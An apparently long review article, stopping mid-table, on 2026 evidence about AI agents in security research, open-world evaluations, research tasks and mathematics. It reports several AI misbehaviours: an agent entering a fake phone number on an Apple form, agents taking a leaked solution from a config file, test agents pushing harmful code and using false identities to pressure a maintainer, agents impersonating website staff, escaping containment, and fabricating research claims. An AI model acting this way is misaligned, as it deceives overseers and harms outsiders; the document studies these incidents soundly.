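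The hashes prevent Anthropic from changing its evidence later, but they don't prove that the documents contain anything important, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't show how many searches found nothing, which is why the approximate numbers of runs for OpenBSD and FFmpeg are useful. Anthropic gave no such figure for the thousands of other flaws it announced.

### What reviewers and maintainers found

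Carlini and colleagues reported in April that expert contractors agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and came within one level in 98%. A larger check in May was less favourable. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity.

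So about 69% of the real flaws deserved a high or critical rating. This is an easier standard than an exact match, since a flaw could drop from critical to high and still count. Some decline is expected when reviewers check only the highest-rated findings, because the model is more likely to have overrated those. Still, the 89% figure was a poor predictor of how accurate the highest ratings would be. Anthropic had used it in April to suggest that the remaining findings might include over a thousand critical flaws.

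The company now keeps a public dashboard of its disclosures. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for all its Claude models as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have been patched | 629 |

The first figure counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the model produced, before anyone checked it. Outside firms have reviewed only 17% of the candidates and gave priority to the serious ones, so the share they judged valid, 94.2%, can't simply be applied to the rest. That share also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

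Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings straight to maintainers without the firms' independent check, often at the maintainers' request. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts, though a slow one.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger attached to Anthropic's dashboard, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. It also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them.

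VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes is well below the 629 patches on the dashboard. Part of the difference may be due to delay, because Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. VulnCheck also divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives about 0.6%. Maintainers could only act on the candidates reported to them, and 629 patches for 5,087 reports is about 12%.

The catalogue and exploitation figures are better evidence about the campaign's effect on security than about the model's ability. A low exploitation count is the intended result if Anthropic reports a flaw privately and the maintainers fix it before attackers learn of it. The duplicates and withdrawals are more direct evidence about ability. VulnCheck reasonably asks how the rate of valid findings could rise from 91.4% to 94.2% in two months while the ledger gained 1,668 duplicates. Anthropic still counts a duplicate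 as valid, which answers part of that question.

Maintainers can be much stricter judges. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg found 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. The other nine were still awaiting a verdict, but even if all nine are real, fewer than half of the 34 would be vulnerabilities.

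The curl result doesn't directly contradict the 94.2% figure, because a report can describe a real programming error that the maintainer doesn't consider a security problem, and curl is one small case. Researchers have also audited curl heavily, so few flaws remain, and by the earlier formula for precision, a larger share of an agent's reports will then be wrong. Still, the result suggests that a rate measured across many projects can be far too optimistic for a well-maintained one.

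Cloudflare had a better experience. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the false positive rate was lower than human testers'. Cloudflare was a partner in the project, but it was examining its own code and had to deal with any false reports itself.

In October, Anthropic said that it was limited by how many findings people could check. It now lets open-source maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. Checking findings is unlikely to get easier, because Mythos 5.2, released in November, finds flaws better than its predecessors, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

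### The dispute over smaller models

Soon after the April announcement, several security companies argued that much smaller models could find the same flaws. The best-known version of this argument is *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Fort, who works for AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. Fort used two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD and another in FreeBSD, a related operating system.

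Fort extracted the function that contained each flaw, added some context and asked eight models to assess it. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one, a small open-weight model, fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Another explained it partly, and the rest did worse. Fort concluded that the scaffold and the expertise built into it matter more than the model.

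Fort acknowledged that this did not test whether models could find flaws in a whole codebase. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. These six models had detected the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

These figures show how little the first result establishes by itself. Suppose 2% of a program's functions contain a flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. The share of its reports that are correct is then

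0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.67) ≈ 3%.

Repaired code is an especially hard test because it looks almost the same as flawed code. The models would probably raise fewer false alarms on other code. Of the six models, only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both the flawed and repaired versions.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested whether five models could find each flaw when given the entire file containing it, much as Anthropic's scaffold assigned a file to each agent. No model fully identified either flaw in eight attempts at each. The models did far better when given only the relevant function. On the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then named the right function and explained part of the mechanism every time. Semgrep also argues that AISLE's prompts came close to describing how the flaws worked.

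Semgrep's experiment is a fairer imitation of the original task than Fort's, but it doesn't show that the five models were incapable of the task. A model that fails eight times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. When given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the mechanism in two of eight attempts. A model that gets that far a quarter of the time has a 94% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw during a search of 1,000 runs rather than eight.

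Extra attempts help only if something can tell the correct report from the false ones. Another Semgrep article, *Mythos*, makes the related objection that rediscovering a published flaw means little unless the tester also reports the false positives and shows that the method works on other flaws.

Later work by the other side answered part of this objection by searching for new flaws:

- AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a simple scaffold that scans an entire codebase with small models. It found the FreeBSD flaw again without being told where to look, along with new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. The showcased flaw it found was the one that all eight models had recognised in Fort's easier test.
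- APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published a researcher's account of building a scaffold around Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight model GLM 5.1. The researcher reproduced some of Anthropic's results and found new zero-days.

Vidoc Security also reports progress on several of the showcased flaws with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, using a workflow that divides the code into chunks. Neither model is small, so these results are better evidence on whether Mythos Preview was necessary than on whether a cheap model is enough.

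Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 serious zero-days in Anthropic's February campaign, so finding them didn't require Mythos Preview. The stronger claim, that the choice of model hardly matters, is difficult to reconcile with the crash ladder results. Anthropic gave three models the same entry points and one run at each, and the newest caused more than twice as many crashes.

The advantage is clearest after an agent has found a flaw. Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same scaffold as Mythos Preview, and they found a fair number of the same bugs. They often described a bug well but stopped without establishing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview more often combined several minor flaws into a working demonstration. Fort's tests don't rule out this difference, because the models in them only described how an attack might work and had no tools to build one.

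## Single long projects in live settings

In its searches for unknown flaws, Anthropic ran agents hundreds or thousands of times on isolated copies of software. In the open-world evaluations described earlier, other researchers have given an agent one long job among real customers, companies and websites, and then studied closely how it went. Seventeen researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to conduct these evaluations regularly.

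### An agent publishes an app

In the first CRUX experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because many benchmarks already test coding, and they wanted to know whether an agent could handle Apple's other requirements. A developer has to sign the app digitally, supply screenshots and descriptions, post a privacy policy online, answer compliance questions and deal with Apple's reviewers.

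The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose scaffold that supports long-running tasks. It had a virtual Mac, an email account, an Apple developer account and an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers kept most of OpenClaw's default settings but had the agent check for news from Apple every five minutes instead of every 30. The agent could ask for help, and someone checked on it once a day.

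The run would succeed if the app appeared on the App Store. Kapoor and colleagues also counted how often people had to step in and separated the agent's own failings from obstacles it could not have avoided.

They first did two dry runs, which exposed many problems with the scaffold. They stopped both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Preparing the environment took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model costs.

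In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, post a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

People intervened five times. Apple blocks automated clicks on sensitive dialogs, so a person had to approve a security prompt. Someone also had to log in to the developer account and restart OpenClaw after a crash. Apple's rules also required human approval before the app's release. Only the fifth intervention reflected a failing of the agent, which could not find credentials the team had given it earlier. It asked for help and, after a hint, found a stored key that let it continue.

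Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgement call. That judgement seems right if the experiment measures what Opus 4.6 can do, but someone deciding whether to rely on Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw would count the crash as a failure, because a person had to restart the run.

The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it because spammers might use agents to submit apps in bulk. If the preparation were spread over a thousand apps, it would add about five cents and half a minute of work to each. This estimate assumes that one setup could serve them all and that Apple would not notice, but the experiment did not test either assumption.

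### What the logs added

The app was published, so a pass/fail score would have counted the run as a success. It would have missed that the agent entered a made-up phone number, one reserved for fiction, in Apple's review form. It would also have missed that the agent did this without asking for help, although it had asked for help with the credentials earlier. Apple approved the app, and the team discovered the fake number only when it reviewed the logs later.

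Counting interventions would also have missed the invented number. It may even have encouraged the agent to invent one, because the agent knew that unnecessary requests for help would count against it.

While waiting for Apple, the agent also cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 without being asked. It began handing the status checks to sub-agents, which did not have to process the whole record of the run, and it kept shorter daily notes. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

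The app's sound switch did nothing, and a screenshot in its store listing had obvious formatting errors. Apple's approval was a real outside judgement, but weak evidence of quality. Because the reviewers raised no objections, the run did not show whether the agent could deal with a rejection.

Reading logs can also correct benchmark scores. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that agents had taken the solution to a Cybench challenge from a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. A grader that checks only the flag would have counted this as a success.

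Reading logs thoroughly takes a long time, however. According to The Record, AISI had more than 212,000 messages to review when it investigated one set of 122 security runs. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 590 hours. The log of a single long project can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so researchers partly automate the search and may miss things. Kapoor and colleagues concede that they may have missed behaviour in their logs, which they published so that others could look. Reviewers can prove from a log that an agent invented a phone number, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the agent behaved well throughout.

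### Why the researchers told the agent about the test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. Kapoor and colleagues decided to tell the agent it was being evaluated, partly because they expected concealment to fail. Capable models pick up on cues, and because CRUX publishes its experiments, a future agent could find a description of its own test while working.

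The researchers also argue that awareness matters less when the question is what a model can do. An agent that gets an app published has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. Telling the agent about its situation also let the researchers explain that it could hand off certain obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. Otherwise it might have avoided asking for help and failed for a reason unrelated to its ability.

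The argument about ability is sound for successes, but it doesn't cover failures, since an agent that knows about a test could deliberately underperform. It also doesn't cover conduct. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent the phone number, so the episode is poor evidence of how often the agent would invent details for an ordinary user.

### A compiler, a shop and a village

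Three earlier projects gave agents longer or less predictable work. The details here come from Kapoor and colleagues' survey of ten such evaluations.

| Project | Length | Reported cost | People's role during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store (CRUX) | 10 days | About $1,000 | Five interventions |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | About $20,000 | Monitoring |
| Anthropic's office shop | Weeks | Not disclosed | Monitoring |
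| AI Village | Months | About $50,000 a year | None after setup |

Carlini had Claude agents write the C compiler from scratch. It passed 99% of a demanding standard test suite and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. But the programs it produced were less efficient than those from GCC, a widely used compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the compiler reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. One user reported that it could not compile "hello world", the usual first program for beginners, without further setup.

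Enthusiasts saw the compiler as months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a product well below professional standards. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the dispute to the project not specifying what it was measuring. The compiler is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified goal. It is much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use, because that depends on qualities that test suites hardly cover.

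A project with a less clearly defined goal began in June 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small automated store in Anthropic's office. The agent managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers for several weeks, and lost money through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. A second phase, with newer models and several locations, made a profit each week. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where it can hire staff.

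Profit is a convenient measure of success because it exists whether or not anyone is running a test, but it can miss serious weaknesses. During the profitable second phase, Wall Street Journal journalists who were testing the agent talked it into giving away stock. Better models also may not account for all of the improvement in profit, since the locations changed too.

The AI Village, which the organisation AI Digest has run since April 2025, is probably the least structured of these projects. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity or organising an event. During 2025 they repeatedly invented facts, misjudged their own progress, got stuck in loops and struggled with graphical interfaces. Models from late 2025 did noticeably better, but the agents' goals changed over time, so nobody can reliably measure the improvement.

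All these results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed, so they are better evidence about the method than about what agents can do at the end of 2026. Kapoor and colleagues planned a new experiment every one to two months, on subjects including AI research, governance, complex software and physical tasks. The App Store run appears to be the only experiment outside AI research that they have published so far.

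### The weaknesses of a single run

The App Store run is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Building and submitting the app cost just $25, but each repeat would also have put another test app in front of Apple's reviewers.

Other teams can't reproduce such a run exactly, because live services change. Apple might tighten its rules in response to the experiment, for example. Solutions also accumulate online, so an agent that succeeds next year may have found a description of how an earlier one did it. CRUX publishes its logs, which makes its results easier to check but also adds to this problem.

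When people help an agent, it is hard to tell how much of the result is the agent's own work. After the hint about the credentials, the App Store agent recovered by a different route from the one the team member had suggested, and nobody knows whether it would have recovered alone. Existing software can also make this hard to judge. An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to recreate most of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, for about $1,100. Next.js's test suites described in detail what the new version had to do, and an existing tool supplied much of the functionality.

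Judging the result may also take an expert and a good deal of time, which limits who can run these evaluations or interpret them.

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for designing and reporting open-world evaluations:

1. State what ability the run measures and what would follow from a success.
2. Allow people to clear incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they step in.
3. Analyse the agent's logs and publish them.
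4. Monitor the run as it happens, for example with a second agent that flags anomalies.
5. Do dry runs first to find faults in the scaffold and the grading.
6. Report the cost along with the result.

Almost every earlier evaluation in their survey lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs or a report of cost alongside ability. The App Store experiment did better, but it lacked the live monitoring they now recommend. With it, someone might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it.

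The recommendations let readers see what happened in a run and how much help the agent had, but they still can't estimate the agent's reliability from one run.

### Harm to people outside the test

An invented phone number is a minor problem for Apple. Agents in the AI Village caused a larger nuisance when they tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Much more seriously, agents in security tests in 2026 acted against uninvolved people and organisations.

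AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a July test in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks across 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

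The agents had the structured task of finding something like a protected piece of data in a prepared network. This kind of harm therefore does not require a broad goal. The internet connection exposed outsiders, and AISI had deliberately allowed it to give the agents the resources of a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

Mistakes in the test may have contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so AISI does not think the mistakes fully explain the behaviour. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

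Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not reliable rates of misconduct for the two models, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online, and most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity.

AISI's case was one of several:

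- OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.
- OpenAI disclosed two more incidents on the same day as AISI, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*. In one of them, a model broke into a real website.
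- In October, agents in an outside company's evaluation probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. They did not access any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026).
- Agents working on public benchmarks tried to register on the website of the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to a volunteer's account in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list of agent activity online.

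These cases had different causes. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) distinguishes an agent that acts outside its remit from one that escapes its sandbox. AISI's agents already had internet access and did not escape. OpenAI had not given internet access to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the containment failed.

EDRM also points out that Irregular, the company that tested agents with Wiz, ran the environments involved in the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed and in one of those that OpenAI disclosed. These three disclosures are weaker evidence of a widespread problem than three independent ones would be, because they share a tester and perhaps some of the same weaknesses in setup.

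AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left on the site and to notify the users the agents had contacted. It now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. It will also check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. OpenAI promised similar changes after the Hugging Face attack, including restricted internet access, more isolated sandboxes and closer monitoring of the models' reasoning, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

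Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also made the need for live monitoring his main point about the AISI incident. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes him as saying that detection after the fact will not be enough. The App Store experiment was checked daily, which would not have met that standard.

Tighter controls will make some live tests less realistic, though how much depends on the task. The compiler agents worked in a sandbox throughout. The App Store agent needed access to Apple, GitHub and email, and testers could probably have limited it to those services without changing the result much. A fixed list of permitted sites would work far less well for the AI Village, because its agents decide for themselves whom to contact.

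## Open-ended research compared with research benchmarks

In security, open-ended searches revealed abilities that saturated benchmarks could no longer measure. In research, by contrast, most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that agents do well on benchmarks but fail at the open-ended work those benchmarks are meant to represent. The main exception is mathematics, where AI models proved famous conjectures that autumn, often from a single prompt.

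### METR's longer tasks and its judgement tasks

METR needed new tasks because the best models were close to the limit of what the old ones could measure. METR (2026) expanded its suite in January and re-estimated 14 models on it, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded version nearly saturated. This made the estimates imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them.

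In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, this length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold at the earlier doubling time of about four months.

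The new level roughly agrees with the old suite. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would have reached about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as if it were exact. Allowing for the uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, for example from 40 hours to 17 or 92. The doubling time could still be biased if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

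METR also included tasks that call for judgement and give no quick feedback. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

No program can grade an evaluation design, and its designer may not know whether it is good until they have built it and run it on several models. These tasks therefore lack the success signal that the rest of the suite depends on. Interpreting a score of zero requires knowing how many designs METR's staff read and how often human proposals pass the same test, because most ideas for evaluations probably fail, whether they come from people or models.

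### Two research papers in six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, some of whom also ran the App Store experiment, gave an agent whole research projects. They chose two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agent could not look up the answers. They gave the agent each paper's research question and asked it to do its own research and write its own paper. The original authors then graded the result. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

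They wanted a stricter standard than peer review. The Tokyo company Sakana AI had earlier sent three papers by its "AI Scientist" to conference reviewers, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Kapoor considers peer review an unreliable measure of quality, especially for AI research, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). Authors who have worked on the same question should be more able and more willing to find faults than a busy reviewer.

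The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a modified version of the OpenClaw scaffold. It had internet access, computing hardware, sub-agents and software that simulated peer review, and it could spend six days and about $3,000 on each paper. The two projects were to develop a method for precisely controlling a chatbot's personality and a detector that flags when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

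The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote plausible literature reviews, caught its own fabrications and did not game the task. Its scientific judgement was much worse. It committed to a hypothesis too early and rarely went back when a method failed. It then narrowed its conclusions until they meant very little, and its reviews of its own work were too lenient.

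The agent also stopped early. ifeng's *智能的边界* (2026) reports that the agent used less than half of its model budget and responded to negative feedback by patching its conclusions instead of redesigning the experiments. A bigger token budget helped agents with long security tasks, but it would not have helped this agent, which didn't use all the budget it had.

Critics object that a scaffold with more guardrails would have prevented some of these failures. METR's 2024 scheme helps separate failures that a better scaffold could prevent from real limitations of the model. Submitting work with plenty of budget left is one of METR's examples of a spurious bottleneck, which an extra check in the scaffold might remove. Failing to notice that a line of research won't work looks more like a real limitation. The researchers accept that they measured a model and a scaffold together. They also tried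 GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw many of the same failures, which makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused them all. But a scaffold built for research might do better than either.

The choice of graders may also have lowered the agent's scores. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers and favoured those that resembled their own ideas. An author grading a shadow paper could likewise undervalue an approach that differs from the published one. However, the graders' main complaints concerned reasoning, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed tests, which is a fault regardless of the approach a grader prefers. Replacing the authors with a language model would not solve the problem, because the automated judges in Evans's study agreed only weakly with the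 experts.

Two papers are also a very small sample.

### Larger samples

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a similar result with many more papers. Scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for following up one of their own papers and the conditions that any good follow-up would have to meet. Follow-ups can be graded against these conditions even though the problems have no known answer. Nine agents wrote 15 follow-ups each, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing.

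None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate would be below about 2.2%, at 95% confidence. For any single agent, 15 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 18%. The standard is demanding, though, so a paper that failed to meet it could still contain useful work.

More seriously, 114 of the papers (84%) failed an integrity check. Most often, the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The Princeton agent caught its own fabrications, which suggests that false claims are not inevitable. Its scaffold included instructions to check its progress, but the models and tasks also differed, so the checks may not explain the difference.

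False claims also turn up when a task has a numerical result. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, examined 119 existing runs on 12 tasks, which involved training language models, designing chips and breaking a record for training speed. They ignored the final scores and looked at how each agent handled evidence. A language model picks out quotations from the agent's log, and a program confirms that each quotation is really there. The program then links what the agent claimed to the actions that tested the claim. Most scores are the share of opportunities that the agent took:

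score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered.

After each experiment, an agent can read the result and draw a conclusion from it. In one run, the agent did this for 30 of its 62 experiments.

When checked against the logged results, only 16% to 29% of agents' claimed improvements were real. Agents also often failed to revise their ideas. On the language-model training tasks, GPT-5.6 repaired or explained an average of 43% of the ideas that its own evidence had contradicted, and GLM-5.2 averaged 67%. This fits the Princeton agent's tendency not to reconsider. The method depends on what the logs contain, and some omit the model's reasoning, which lowers some scores and leaves too little material to calculate others. Opus 5 received no revision score.

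On nine of ten tasks, the best run included more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. Continued exploration may improve results, or a run that is already going well may leave the agent more room to explore.

Agents appear to be better at checking results than at having ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which 936 agents wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. Thirty-five laboratories supplied hardware, budgets and research topics, but the people there were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code. Agents that did this checked results reliably, but the agents had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI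 scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the research as rigorous but still in need of human guidance.

Choosing a question may be harder for models than planning how to answer it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. However, Hall and Myers also cite other analyses of "experimental research taste" in which AI already exceeds a human expert baseline.

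### Research tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies can also measure how often agents complete work assigned by in-house researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the claim is about fairly structured work.

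OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, a second report with the same main title, estimates the share of tasks that agents finished unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

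These figures look small compared with a time horizon of a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. It compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark scores would predict. Naam calculates the predicted time horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so they are not METR measurements.

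For matching models, the predicted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model of 1 September, the predicted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Agents can have a 12-minute horizon at the 80% standard and still finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours if success declines slowly as tasks get longer. METR's logistic curve passes through both points (taking 2.8 hours as the middle of the range) when its slope *b* is about 0.58. That curve crosses 50% at roughly two hours. By the 50% standard, Astra's horizon of about 40 hours on METR's suite would be about 19 times the internal figure. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it suggests that the gap is real and that using an 80% standard makes it look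 larger.

### Whether the two horizons measure the same thing

An automatically graded benchmark has to leave out work that a program can't grade. Naam regards this as a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks and credits METR with trying to correct it. Tasks from real work are a less controlled sample, because researchers choose what to hand over and may phrase a request badly or ask for something that turns out to be impossible.

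Impossible tasks can greatly lower an agent's measured 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of seven hours on solvable tasks. If 19% of its tasks are impossible, it must complete nearly 99% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its measured 80% horizon falls to about ten minutes, although its ability hasn't changed.

But impossible tasks alone can't explain OpenAI's other figure. The same agent would still finish about 72% of all tasks lasting two to four hours, well above the 46% OpenAI reports. Most of the remaining gap is presumably because real work is harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length.

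Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. The longer tasks give a different impression. Between March and October, the odds of success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.85. If the slope of the curve stays the same, the time horizon grows by a factor of

2.85^(1/*b*).

This is about 3.7 if *b* is 0.8, the slope for the agent in the example above, and about 6 if *b* is 0.58. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor over the same seven months is 3.8. Progress on multi-hour tasks inside OpenAI therefore seems to have kept up with METR's trend, though from a much lower level. Agents may have improved at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones.

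The comparison assumes that the tasks stayed equally hard. OpenAI says its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex work, which would make the internal figures understate progress. But researchers may also have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would make the figures overstate it.

Naam's argument does not cover Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

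The two horizons measure different things. METR's figure is a better guide to how fast agents are improving at well-specified work, while the internal figures better show how much work a researcher can hand over and expect to get back finished.

### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

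One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is extremely hard. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

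This is strong evidence against the idea that AI models can only recombine what they have seen. The studies in which agents had few new ideas don't show that AI models are incapable of them, because a model has now had at least one that impressed an expert.

The model still made progress on only about 9% of the problems, and fewer if only complete solutions count. An agent with the same success rate at writing research papers would fail both Princeton projects 82% of the time, so those two failures alone don't show that AI is worse at research than at mathematics. The results in *Into the Unknown* are harder to explain this way, because 135 independent failures in a row would be extremely unlikely with a 9% success rate.

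The mathematics problems were open-ended only in that nobody knew the answer and the model had to find its own method. People had already chosen the questions and stated exactly what would count as a solution.

### What a checkable answer contributes

The success signal seems to account for much of the difference between the security, mathematics and research results.

| Work | Who chose the problem | What confirmed success | Result |
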